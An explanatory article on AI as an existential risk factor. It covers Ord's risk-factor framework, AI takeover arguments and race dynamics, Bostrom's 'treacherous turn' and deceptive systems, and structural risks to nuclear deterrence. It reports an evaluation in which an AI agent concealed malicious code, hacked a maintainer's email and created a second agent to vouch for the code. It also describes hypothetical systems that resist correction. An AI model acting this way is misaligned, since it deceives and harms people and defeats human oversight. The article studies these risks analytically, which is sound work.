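# AI as an Existential Risk Factor: How AI Could Raise Other Catastrophic Risks

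## What an existential risk factor is

An existential risk factor is an event or condition that raises the probability of an existential catastrophe, whether or not it could itself be one. The idea took its present form in *The Precipice* (2020), a book by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord on the threats to humanity's long-term future. Ord's main example is war between great powers. Humanity would probably survive such a war, but the war, or even the fear of it, could drive states to invent worse weapons and stop them from cooperating against other dangers.

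Much of the worry about artificial intelligence (AI) concerns systems that escape human control and cause a catastrophe themselves. Some researchers argue that AI could also be a risk factor, making other catastrophes more likely by destabilizing nuclear deterrence, bringing great powers closer to war, damaging shared knowledge and weakening institutions.

### Catastrophe, risk and factor

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or an unrecoverable loss of humanity's long-term potential. The forum essay *What is existential security?* lists the three forms Toby Ord has in mind: extinction, a permanent collapse of civilisation, and a dystopia that people can never escape. In a 2018 EA Global talk, *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord*, he illustrated the dystopia with a Nazi Reich that lasted a thousand years and then perhaps a million.

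In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves finds at least two faults with the simpler definition of existential catastrophe as extinction alone. One is that humanity will inevitably die out at some point, so extinction itself cannot be the thing to prevent, and its importance depends on how much of a possible future is lost with it.

A global catastrophe becomes an existential one only if humanity never recovers. Ord pointed out on the Future of Life Institute's podcast *The Precipice* (2020) that the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people of Europe, yet civilisation there did not collapse. Disasters of that size are global catastrophes, though the term has no single precise definition, according to the review *Extinction of the human species*. One threshold in use is the death of a tenth of the world's population. Ord guessed on the same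 podcast that humanity would survive even a full-scale nuclear war. An argument that AI makes some disaster more likely therefore still has to show how the disaster could become permanent.

Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe over a stated period, which for Ord is usually the next hundred years. A risk factor raises that probability, and a security factor lowers it. The encyclopedia entry *Existential risk factor* defines the two as a pair. They are often opposite states of the same variable. For example, war between great powers is a risk factor, and a durable peace between them is a security factor.

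### The model from public health

Ord worked on global health before turning to existential risk, and he took the idea of a risk factor from that field. Researchers on the Global Burden of Disease study have long measured how much healthy life people lose, and to what causes. They use disability-adjusted life-years, which add the years lost to early death to the years lived with disability. They then break down the total by disease, with separate figures for cancer and heart disease, for example.

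A single risk factor can also contribute to many diseases. Smoking, for example, causes lung cancer, heart disease and many other illnesses, though it is not itself a disease. Researchers estimate its contribution by asking how much ill health would disappear if smoking fell from its present level to zero. IHME's *Risk factors driving the global burden of disease* (2024) puts smoking among the three leading risk factors for early death and poor health in 2021, alongside high blood pressure and high blood sugar.

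People who study existential risk had mostly considered only specific risks: asteroids, supervolcanoes, pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Great-power war fits none of these categories well. Brian Tse made the comparison with tobacco in another conference talk, *Risks from great power conflicts* (EA Global, 2018).

The analogy with public health is weaker on evidence than on structure. Epidemiologists can compare millions of smokers with millions of non-smokers, and Vivarium Research's *Risk Factors* explains that disease-burden researchers model only effects that meet a standard of proof for causation. Nobody has observed an existential catastrophe or compared a group of worlds that had great-power wars with a group that had none. Researchers can ask the same question about existential risk that they ask in public health, but they have to rely on judgement because they lack comparable data.

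### Measuring a factor's contribution

Ord's verbal definition goes readily into symbols. Let X be an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years, and let f be the level of some factor, such as the threat of great-power war. Then:

Contribution of f = Pr(X | f at its present level) − Pr(X | f at its minimum)

Pr(X | f) is the probability of X given that level of f. The factor's contribution is how much total risk would fall if the factor went away and everything else ran its course. This contribution is measured in percentage points of existential risk, so it can be compared directly with the risk from asteroids or pandemics. Ord regards this as one of the idea's main attractions.

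The "present level" means the course the factor is now expected to take, not a world frozen as it is today, since Ord's estimates already allow for a good chance that humanity will start to take the dangers seriously. In the 2018 talk he said that without such a response he would put the century's risk at a third or a half. The minimum has to be something one imagines bringing about, as when Ord speaks of pressing a button that rules out great-power war. A world that happens to stay peaceful probably also has calmer leaders and better treaties, so a comparison with that world would credit the absence of war with safety that came partly from the leaders and treaties.

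No such button exists, so a second measure is often more useful in practice. The marginal effect of a factor is the change in Pr(X) for a small change in f, starting from the present level:

Marginal effect of f = dPr(X)/df, at the present level

A factor can contribute a lot to existential risk even when reducing it slightly would barely help. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a great-power war this century is 30%, and that eliminating it would cut existential risk by 1.7 percentage points. If existential risk rises linearly with the chance of war, each point off the chance of war would cut existential risk by about 0.06 points. But the relationship may not be linear. If even a modest chance of war is enough to make states stockpile dangerous weapons, most of the added risk is already present when the chance of war is low. Lowering that chance from 30% to 29% would then change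 almost nothing, even though eliminating it would still cut existential risk by 1.7 points.

### Ord's numbers

Ord puts total existential risk over the next hundred years at about one in six. He told Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, that removing the chance of great-power war would cut that risk by something like a tenth. A tenth of one in six is about 1.7 percentage points. In Clearer Thinking's *How can we save the world?* (2021), he described a fall from about 16% to 14.5%, and said that the exact figures mattered less than the drop being more than one percentage point.

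| Subject of the estimate | Ord's estimate, next 100 years |
|---|---|
| All existential risk | about 1 in 6 |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Great-power war, as a risk factor | about 1 in 60 |
| Climate change, as a risk factor | between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 |
| Climate change, as a direct cause | 1 in 1,000 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| All natural risks together | 1 in 10,000 |

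These are rough judgements. Ord writes that each estimate in the book could easily be three times too high or too low, and the essay *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* finds even that margin surprisingly narrow given the subject. *A Critique of The Precipice*, a four-author entry in a red-teaming contest, welcomes the distinction between risks and risk factors but says the probabilities rest on Ord's intuition, general knowledge and consultation of experts. The four writers add that they know of no evidence that forecasting works more than about five years ahead. Ord's figure for great-power war has also shrunk since 2018, when he guessed that ruling out such a war might cut total risk from 17% to 10%, four times the reduction he gave in 2020. Later writers have built numerical models of the same question, and 80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* gives a range of 0.05%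 to 2% for the part of the risk that comes directly from war.

The table still helps show how a factor raises risk. Nuclear war is the most obvious way for a great-power war to end in existential catastrophe, and Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe from nuclear war at one in a thousand. The figure for great-power war as a factor is roughly seventeen times that. On these numbers, most of its effect must come from increasing other risks, chiefly the large ones. States at odds with one another are worse at controlling engineered pathogens or advanced AI, and quicker to build weapons nobody has thought of yet.

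How much a risk factor matters depends heavily on the size of the risk it acts on. Suppose there is a one in twenty chance of extreme warming, which would multiply the existential risk from natural pandemics by ten. Ord puts that pandemic risk at about one in 10,000, so the warming adds less than 0.005 percentage points. Suppose instead that the ordinary strain of dealing with climate change makes the AI problem a tenth worse than it would otherwise have been. That strain accounts for about 0.9 percentage points of Ord's 10% estimate of existential risk from AI, some two hundred times as much. Ord is therefore sceptical of "double catastrophe" arguments, in which two unlikely disasters have to coincide. Two independent events with a one in a hundred chance each will both happen only once in 10,000 times, so such arguments need a reason why one disaster would help bring on the other. However,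 he told Wiblin and colleagues that few people had tried to build the strongest version of these arguments and that he might be wrong.

### Why contributions overlap

The contributions of several risk factors can't be added up to give their combined share of total risk, because some catastrophes depend on more than one factor. Suppose, again with invented figures, that total risk is 16 points. Great-power war alone accounts for one point and failing institutions alone for another. Two more come from catastrophes that need both, such as a war that competent diplomacy would have stopped. Eliminating either war or institutional failure would reduce the total by three points. Eliminating both would reduce it by four points, not six, because the two shared points can be removed only once.

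In the extreme case, every catastrophe needs both conditions. Each factor then contributes all 16 points, and the contributions add up to twice the total. The contributions can also add up to less than the total. If either condition alone is enough to cause a catastrophe, removing only one doesn't prevent it, so each factor contributes zero, although removing both would prevent the catastrophe.

Factors also overlap when one acts through another, which epidemiologists call mediation. Obesity raises blood pressure, and high blood pressure causes strokes, so some strokes are attributed to both. AI may act through war in the same way. If AI makes a great-power war more likely, part of the existential risk attributed to war is also attributable to AI. Adding the two figures would count that part twice, even if each is correct.

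### AI as a direct and an indirect risk

Direct AI risk is the risk that AI systems themselves cause an existential catastrophe. For example, a company might build a system more capable than any person, with goals that differ from those its makers intended. The system might then acquire money, computers and influence, prevent anyone from correcting it, and take permanent control of the future. Ord had a case like this in mind when he made his one-in-ten estimate. He gives a 50% chance that people will create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future if they do.

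Indirect AI risk is existential risk that AI adds by making some other catastrophe more likely, worse or harder to recover from. Suppose a navy uses AI to sift sonar and satellite data, and becomes good at finding the missile submarines that a rival relies on to strike back after a nuclear attack. In the next crisis, the rival's leaders fear losing the submarines and fire first, and civilisation never recovers from the war. Every AI system in this example works as its operators wish, and a table arranged by immediate cause would list the catastrophe under nuclear war. Writers on AI governance call this type of harm structural risk, because it comes from how AI changes the situation people and states are in.

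Climate change already appears twice in Ord's estimates, once as a direct cause and once as a factor, and AI can do the same. A single model that plans and writes software at a superhuman level might seize power in one possible future. In another it might stay obedient while its existence convinces a rival state that time is running out. Let D be a catastrophe that AI systems themselves bring about and O any other existential catastrophe. If a world without advanced AI has no risk of D, then:

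AI's contribution = Pr(D | AI on its present course) + [Pr(O | AI on its present course) − Pr(O | no advanced AI)]

The term before the brackets is direct risk, and the difference inside them is indirect risk. The difference could be negative, since AI might help people detect a new pathogen sooner or verify an arms treaty. If such benefits outweighed the harms, AI would be a security factor for every catastrophe except those it caused directly.

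Ord's one-in-ten estimate does not show how much of the risk from AI is direct and how much is indirect. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* separates five kinds of AI catastrophe, from a system that strategises to seize power to one that destabilises nuclear strategy as a by-product of its intended use, and says it is unclear which of them the estimate covers. Ord's discussion is mostly about the seizure of power, so the estimate can reasonably be read as largely direct risk. If so, and if AI doubled the existential risk from nuclear war, it would add a tenth of a percentage point on Ord's numbers, compared with ten points of direct risk. Anyone who thinks the indirect risk is large has to believe that nuclear war is more dangerous than Ord thinks, or that AI acts through several routes at once, including some that increase the biggest risks. For example, a frightened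 state that skips safety tests to keep up with its rivals also raises the direct risk from AI.

Four indirect routes come up most often:

- Nuclear deterrence: AI could make a state doubt that its weapons would survive an attack, or shorten the time its leaders have to decide, and so give them a reason to fire first.
- Great-power war: competition over AI could sharpen hostility between the strongest states and tempt one that expects to fall behind to attack while it still can.
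- Collective epistemics, meaning a society's ability to find out what is true, agree on it and act on it: AI could flood public debate with cheap falsehood and persuasion, until people no longer believe a true warning.
- Institutions: AI could overload, corrupt or hollow out the governments and international bodies that keep a crisis from growing into a catastrophe.

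## The view that the main danger is a direct AI takeover

Some of the people most alarmed by AI think these indirect routes matter less than a takeover by AI systems themselves. They worry about wars, propaganda and weak governments mainly because these could make a takeover more likely.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, hold the starkest version of this view. In 2023 they signed a one-sentence open letter that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They recall in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that they thought the letter "a severe understatement".

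### One project in the lead

An earlier book, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), describes the strategic reasoning behind this view. Bostrom asked what would happen once machines could outthink people in practically every field. AI that does AI research would speed up its own improvement. Bostrom calls the rise from human level to superintelligence the takeoff. The leading project might come out of it with a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead in technology and other resources to dominate the world completely.

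Whether one project completes the takeoff before its rivals begin depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the leader's head start. Bostrom looked at six technologies over which the United States and the Soviet Union competed, including the fission bomb and satellite launches, and found that the second country trailed the first by 1 to 60 months. A takeoff lasting days would be over before a rival caught up, while one lasting decades would probably give several projects time to go through it at once.

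A takeoff of intermediate length could still produce a single winner. Suppose it takes a year, and the leader starts six months ahead. Progress is slow for the first nine months, until the system is doing most of the work of improving itself. It then reaches superintelligence in three more months. The leader finishes three months before its rival begins rapid self-improvement.

The outcome then depends on the winning system's goals. Bostrom argues that intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a very capable system need not care about people. He also argues that systems with very different goals would have similar reasons to gather resources and remove threats. For example, a machine built only to calculate the digits of pi could use the matter and energy that people need to live. Once such a system was in charge, it would stop anyone from replacing it, so its makers would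 not get a second attempt.

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubted part of this view. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on the book, he agreed that very fast gains in capability could give one project a decisive lead, but he saw little reason to think of AI as exceptional without them. The researcher Ben Garfinkel has also questioned whether the change would be sudden. In 80,000 Hours' *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he describes AI systems that take on a few more human tasks each year.

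A takeover could also happen without a single winner, if many systems built by several companies together ended up with more power than people have. This is why people still fear a takeover even after dropping the assumption that one project would pull far ahead.

### Why a takeover would be permanent

By November 2026 Christiano was on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit behind OpenAI, and was far more worried. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), a Forbes Australia report on that year's Hinton Lectures in Toronto, quotes him warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defines a takeover as AI systems pursuing their own goals and making the decisions on Earth, as humans do today. Anyone who wanted to stop them, including the US president, would be as powerless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military.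 Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die. Even if they didn't, he said, a takeover would be "the end of human sovereignty and self-determination".

A takeover of this kind is almost by definition an existential catastrophe, because people who cannot stop the systems cannot undo what the systems do. Wars and failed governments usually leave survivors who can rebuild. Ord, for example, guesses that humanity would survive a full-scale nuclear war. Ladish goes further in *One Hundred Opinions on Nuclear War* and thinks civilization would recover, though perhaps not quickly.

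An unlikely catastrophe can pose more existential risk than a much likelier one if humanity is far less likely to recover from it. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI takeover has a 5% chance of happening and that 90% of takeovers would be existential. Takeover then accounts for 4.5 percentage points of existential risk. If a great-power war has a 30% chance of happening but humanity would fail to recover from only 1% of such wars, the war itself accounts for 0.3 points. It would have to be unrecoverable 15% of the time to match takeover.

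It is uncertain whether an AI takeover would permanently destroy humanity's potential, and whether humanity could recover from other catastrophes. Losing control to AI would destroy that potential only if the systems used their control badly, and Bostrom allows that a superintelligence with good values might use it well. AI systems might also seize a company's computers, or even a government, and later lose control of them. As for recovery, nobody has ever had to rebuild after a full-scale nuclear war. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the emphasis on one abrupt event the "decisive" hypothesis and objects to it because damage might add up even if no single event makes it permanent.

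### How likely its holders think it is

People who hold this view consider takeover far more likely than most people consider extinction by any other route. MIRI's *The Problem* puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon. It also quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who once suggested a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 20 years and in April 2024 put the existential threat above 50%. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* (2026) reports that a safety researcher at Anthropic gave a figure of more than 10% for the next ten years. By comparison, Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war at one in a thousand over a century.

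Christiano's figures are for takeover, which people might survive. In the lectures he said that if development went as fast as possible, a takeover within three years was "something like a coin flip". On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), he put the risk of takeover over the next year closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went full speed ahead. He also gave about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if they didn't slow down. If a takeover that soon would require superintelligence, these figures imply that superintelligence, if it arrived within the year, would have well over a 30% chance of leading to a takeover.

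A speaker told a Toronto audience that an AI accident was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room, according to *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* (Gibbs, 2026). That would make an AI accident more likely to kill them than heart disease, cancer or war.

These numbers aren't based on past takeovers, so they are only as good as the arguments for them. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book calls its central thesis unproven because three questions remain open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system.

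MIRI argues that it is hard to give AI the right goals because engineers grow modern systems rather than design them. Training rewards a system for its visible behavior, so the system can learn to behave well in tests without having the goals its makers intended. Its makers would find out for certain only when it had a real opportunity to take over, and by then a mistake could be fatal. Christiano is less pessimistic, though he told Patel that no single current approach had better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will help work out a solution as they improve.

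Christiano's lectures also included an incident from an evaluation by the UK government's AI Security Institute. As Field recounts it, an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code on the software platform GitHub to complete a task. When the software's maintainer got in the way, the agent hid what it had done, hacked the maintainer's email and created a second agent that posed as a user and vouched for the code. This is good evidence that an AI agent will sometimes deceive a person who obstructs its task. It is much weaker evidence that AI could defeat governments, because the agent faced one maintainer and people discovered what it had done.

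MIRI's case that a superintelligence would win rests on speed. As a minimum, MIRI imagines a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times as fast as ordinary people, and so do about two hundred years of thinking every week. It concedes that experiments and construction would slow them down, just as a car a hundred times faster would not make grocery shopping a hundred times quicker. How much they would slow down is hard to say, but it matters a great deal, because if a system needed years of visible construction before it could win, people would have years to stop it.

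Christiano hopes that governments will slow AI development. He thinks this would lower the risk, but he told his audience that it would remain "exceptionally high".

### Rivalry as a cause of takeover

Competition between developers matters on this view because it could make them less careful. Bostrom describes a model in which several teams race to build the first superintelligence. In its simplest form, a team has capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (a perfectly safe system), and safety costs it speed:

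Performance = c − s

The team with the highest performance wins, and its level of precaution, s, determines how safe the first superintelligence is. If all the teams are equally capable, any team that takes precautions loses to one that takes slightly fewer, so they undercut one another until nobody takes any. The pressure to drop precautions eases when capability affects performance more than skipping precautions does, because skipping them is then less likely to change who wins. The pressure grows with the number of teams and, on average, when teams know how well their rivals are doing.

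Bostrom expects most of the harm from competition in such a race to come "not from the smashup of battle but from the downgrade of precaution", though he also considers the possibility that states might attack one another.

Christiano's more immediate worry is that weak security could leave a company unable to make the world safer by slowing down. If it stops because its models are becoming dangerous, a rival state can steal the models, or the methods for building them, and carry on. The company may therefore decide to keep going. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they have fixed their security, which he thinks would take months and possibly up to a year. He cited recent break-ins at OpenAI and Anthropic by "extremely unsophisticated actors" and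 admitted that few people share his view.

Both arguments treat rivalry as a risk factor in Ord's sense. Suppose the risk of takeover is 10% with today's rivalry and would be 7% if the main powers cooperated. Rivalry then contributes three percentage points, thirty times Ord's estimate for nuclear war as a direct cause of existential catastrophe. All three points are direct AI risk, but diplomats could remove them without any technical work on AI. Someone who believes that takeover is the main danger can therefore still think that improving relations between states is among the most important things to do.

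The disagreement is about which paths carry the most risk, particularly those that don't involve a takeover, such as a nuclear war that AI helps to start. Soares, in *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, calls job loss and AI-assisted bioterrorism real issues, but says that solving them would not change the race to superintelligence. He grants that the problems overlap somewhat. For example, MIRI wants governments to build an "off switch" for advanced AI, and notes that it could also help contain a flood of false information from bots during a health emergency.

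People who consider takeover the main danger also disagree about how rivalry causes harm. In Bostrom's model, developers in a less intense race spend more on safety, which makes the result safer. MIRI thinks that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone, however careful its makers were. If so, making the race slightly less intense would barely reduce the risk. MIRI is concerned about rivalry mainly because it makes a worldwide ban harder to achieve.

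*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from the book's online supplement, calls for a treaty with monitoring and enforcement because some countries might continue development regardless. Enforcing a ban against a nuclear power could itself raise the risk of war. That risk is reasonable only if takeover is much more likely than an unrecoverable war, so the case for a strictly enforced ban depends heavily on the probabilities above. The same page suggests that leaders who understood the danger would want to stop. The teams in Bostrom's model would also have much less reason to race if they all believed that winning carelessly would kill them too.

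### Evidence that would move the view

Good behaviour by AI is weaker evidence against this view than it might seem. Bostrom describes a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates while it is weak and acts on its real goals once nobody can stop it. If a safe system and a deceptive one would behave equally well in a test, the test cannot distinguish them. Good behaviour is stronger evidence when a system is too weak to hide its goals, and MIRI thinks the first systems to attempt deception are rather bad at it. A long run of systems that could plan but not yet deceive, and that showed no sign of seeking power, should therefore lower the estimates somewhat.

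A better understanding of AI systems would count for more. MIRI wants a theory that uses a system's behavior in training to predict how it will act when it has a real chance to take over, and says nobody is close to having one. It would accept work on superintelligence only after scientists reached a consensus that people could build it without destroying themselves. It should take less to change Christiano's estimates. One example is a method that he thought was clearly more likely than not to control a superintelligence.

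It will take several years to test the short forecasts. Suppose one person gives superintelligence a one in three chance of arriving within a year and another gives it one in fifty. If it does not arrive, the first person had given that result a 67% chance and the second 98%. The evidence favours the second person's view by a factor of about 1.5, which should not change many minds, though several such years would. Steady progress that gave defenders time to adapt would also weaken the case that takeover is the main danger, since a takeover is harder when no system is far ahead of the others.

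The ranking could change even if the risk of takeover didn't. Research showing that societies would often fail to recover from a nuclear war or a severe pandemic would raise the estimated share of risk that comes from those disasters. The ranking also depends on how soon people expect superintelligence. Slow damage to institutions has little time to become fatal on its own if there is an even chance of a takeover within three years, but much longer if superintelligence is decades away or governments halt its development.

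## The view that AI also raises other catastrophic risks, and how it widened AI strategy

From 2018, a group of researchers, many of them at Oxford, argued that an AI takeover was only one of several ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. Most of them still took the takeover argument seriously, but they thought AI might also contribute to wars, dictatorships and failures of public reasoning. They concluded that people worried about AI should study politics as well as the technology.

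### Four dangers instead of one

The political scientist Allan Dafoe (2018) set out the programme in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Bostrom also worked. Dafoe names four sources of catastrophic risk from advanced AI:

- Robust totalitarianism. Lie detection, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could make a dictatorship very hard to overthrow.
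- War between great powers, possibly nuclear. AI could give a large advantage to whoever strikes first, shift power so fast that a state starts a preventive war, or make a crisis move too quickly for people to manage.
- Superhuman systems whose goals don't match human values.
- Erosion of values through competition. States and companies might keep sacrificing what they care about in order to stay ahead of rivals.

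Only the case of misaligned systems involves takeover. In the other three, every AI system might do exactly what its owner wants. Dafoe treats all four as externalities (harms to people other than those who cause them) and argues that good institutions are close to both necessary and sufficient for dealing with them.

In the agenda, Dafoe gives no probabilities for the four dangers and warns that his focus on extreme risks doesn't mean they are likely. He has very capable AI in mind. His opening scenario is a laboratory that expects to reach superhuman ability in areas such as persuasion and cyber-operations within 6 to 24 months. He thanks Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Ord in the acknowledgements, so the wider view developed among people who already worried about superintelligence.

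### Harm without an accident or a villain

The next year, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) explained in *Thinking About Risks From AI* why such dangers were easy to miss. Analysts usually sorted AI harms into accidents, in which a system behaves in unintended ways, and misuse, in which a person uses it unethically. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted analysts to look further back, at how a technology changes people's incentives.

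They use the railways of 1914 as an example. On one well-known account, interlocking timetables forced European states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis into the First World War. Historians still argue about how much the railways mattered, but if the account is right, the railways contributed to the war while working as their builders intended.

Their main example of AI raising another catastrophic risk is nuclear deterrence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two rivals, A and B, keep missiles on submarines. In a crisis, B's leaders expect to lose 100 units if A attacks first, but 60 if B does, because A would then have fewer missiles to fire back. Attacking first makes sense for B only if its leaders think A is more than 60% likely to attack. While B's submarines are hidden, its leaders think the chance is far lower, because A would face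 destruction in return.

A's navy then adopts AI that can find most of B's submarines by combining satellite images with data from undersea sensors. B knows that A could now attack and expect to survive. A's leaders also know that B is frightened and might fire early, which gives A a reason to fire too. B's estimate would stay below 60% in most crises, but it might reach 60% in a bad one.

Every AI system in the submarine scenario works properly, and A's navy may have bought its system only for defence. Better engineering would increase the danger by making the tracking more accurate, and a more peaceful admiral would help little because B can't observe the admiral's intentions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such situations to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. The remedy has to change the situation for both sides, for instance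 through a treaty that limits tracking. They point out that states have cooperated in this way before, in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol. They also say it is still unclear how plausible the submarine scenario is.

Incentives can also contribute to what looks like an ordinary accident. An Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018 even though it had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive.

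The crash was partly an accident and partly a result of commercial pressure, which makes structural risk awkward as a category. Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone, in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, therefore treat structure mainly as a perspective that one can take on any risk. They say it makes no sense to ask what proportion of AI risk is structural, but one can ask how much a particular risk would fall if incentives were better. They also describe "non-AI" risks partly caused by AI, a category close to indirect AI risk. Some of their examples, such as the spread of dangerous biotechnology to people who want to do damage, require malice. Others, including the loss of secure nuclear forces, require neither malice nor incompetence. In a later comment, Clarke was less keen on the abstraction and preferred simply to remember that harm can come from malice, incompetence, incentives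 or a mixture of all three.

### From other risks to risk factors

In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, written at the Future of Humanity Institute while the change was happening, Tom Adamczewski says that the early case focused on misaligned goals and assumed that AI would improve in a sudden jump. The newer arguments about misuse, great-power war and the erosion of values don't require a jump. But they were less detailed, and he thought the dangers were "rarely existential in scale". A summary for the Alignment Newsletter, posted below his, added that it was unclear why these arguments applied to AI in particular rather than to any important technology.

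Ord's idea of a risk factor partly answers the complaint about scale, because a risk factor need not be an existential risk itself. Dafoe (2020) took up the idea by name in *AI Governance*, an essay with the same main title as his agenda. He argued that a risk factor can deserve as much attention as a more immediate cause, just as policies to reduce smoking can do more against cancer than investing in chemotherapy. He doesn't estimate how large AI's indirect effects are.

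The essay also sets out three perspectives on what AI might be like:

- The superintelligence perspective concerns an AI agent far more capable than people. It is most useful if AI improves very quickly.
- The ecology perspective imagines a world full of different AI systems, some of them agents and others more like services or companies. People could lose their influence gradually, with no single event in which a machine took over.
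- The general-purpose technology perspective compares AI to steam power, electricity or computers. Even fairly mundane AI could make surveillance cheaper, reduce workers' share of income, shift military power and undermine nuclear stability.

These perspectives are compatible. Someone who mainly fears superintelligence might still use the comparison with electricity to anticipate the political conditions in which superintelligence will arrive. In Dafoe's terms, superintelligence is sufficient but not necessary for existential risk from AI.

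The perspectives lead to different priorities. If superintelligence is likely to come soon from rapid self-improvement, the obvious priority is to work with the few groups most likely to build it. If the danger comes from AI as a general-purpose technology, both the risk and the chances to reduce it are spread over many scenarios. Dafoe was unsure which dynamics would matter most, so he recommended a broad portfolio of work. He thought the level of risk could be comparably high on the broader perspectives, but more widely distributed. Someone like Yudkowsky would dispute that, and Dafoe's essay gives no estimate that could settle the disagreement. Dafoe admits that breadth makes it harder to choose what to work on, because many problems in social science then deserve some attention.

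In the handbook chapter *AI Governance*, Dafoe (2022) kept the general-purpose technology perspective but replaced the other two with AI as an information technology and AI as an intelligence technology. He still included great-power war as one of his four clusters of risk and described competition between great powers over security as "among the hardest dynamics to govern".

### Worsening a risk or worsening a risk factor

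Sam Clarke's *Classifying sources of AI x-risk* sorts the routes more finely. Its most useful distinction is between AI that worsens another existential risk and AI that worsens a risk factor. The examples below illustrate Clarke's four main branches.

| Branch | Example | Final cause of the catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI seeks power | Capable AI agents permanently disempower humanity | The AI agents |
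| AI worsens another existential risk | AI exposes hidden nuclear forces, and civilisation never recovers from the war that follows | The nuclear war |
| AI worsens a risk factor | AI sharpens a conflict that destroys trust between states, which later fail to cooperate against an engineered pathogen | The pathogen |
| Powerful AI systems come into conflict | One system threatens to create suffering digital people in order to get its way | The system that carries out the threat |

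The branch for other existential risks also includes lasting dystopias, such as stable totalitarianism and what Clarke calls a "lame" future, in which AI helps people lock in mediocre values or institutions.

War appears in two branches because Clarke sorts it by outcome. It counts as an existential catastrophe if it directly causes extinction or permanent collapse, and as a risk factor if it leaves the world less able to handle other dangers. One reader suggested moving all dangerous technologies into the risk-factor branch. Clarke replied that a pathogen capable of killing everyone is itself a source of existential risk, but admitted that the boundary is fuzzy.

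### Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's map

Most of this work still assumed AI much more capable than any that existed. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) dropped that assumption in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They argue that already documented effects of AI can make known existential risks more likely. They think these effects could become much worse within a decade even if nobody builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with at least human-level general ability. They use "near-term AI" to mean systems that already exist or that developers have a clear path to building. Their examples were mostly recommendation algorithms, facial recognition, fake media and tools for cyberattacks.

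They draw the argument as a graph. Current AI is on the left and six sources of existential risk are on the right: nuclear weapons, pandemics and biotechnology, environmental damage, natural disasters, unaligned AGI and stable repressive regimes. Arrows pass through five areas of society in between:

- Relations between states. Rivalry over AI could become an arms race, in which developers neglect safety and governments divert money and attention from other dangers. It could also lead to a war in which states use nuclear or biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen note that the fear of falling behind China could feed such a race, whether or not China's rise is a danger in itself.
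- Relations between states and companies. Large technology companies can resist regulation and lobby governments, which makes political decisions worse. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted news organisations on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine.
- Relations between states and citizens. AI surveillance makes a lasting repressive regime more feasible.
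- Cybersecurity. If AI helps attackers more than defenders, it raises tension between states. The graph gives cybersecurity no other route to catastrophe.
- The information environment. Algorithms that maximise the time people spend on a site favour content that makes them angry, which encourages polarisation and spreads falsehoods. Politicians then find it harder to compromise, and the public is less likely to cooperate in a pandemic or agree on what to do about the climate.

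Two more arrows go directly from AI to a source of risk. A malicious person could use AI to help design a pathogen, and training AI models emits carbon. The carbon arrow shows that a causal route alone proves little. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite an estimate that training a single language model released 300 tonnes of carbon dioxide, equal to 125 return flights between New York and Beijing. The world emits tens of billions of tonnes a year. AI now uses far more energy than it did then, but many steps still separate that energy use from an existential catastrophe.

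Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen tentatively rank the areas by how many risks each one affects. Relations between states seem particularly important because they affect five of the six sources of risk. Relations between states and citizens seem less important because they affect only the risk of a repressive regime. The researchers call such deductions "speculative at best" because the graph doesn't show how large each effect is. Counting arrows also ignores how much has to happen along each route, and one short route could carry more risk than several long ones. Surveillance could help to produce a permanent tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. An arms race would first have to cause a war or a badly built AGI, and humanity would then have to fail to recover.

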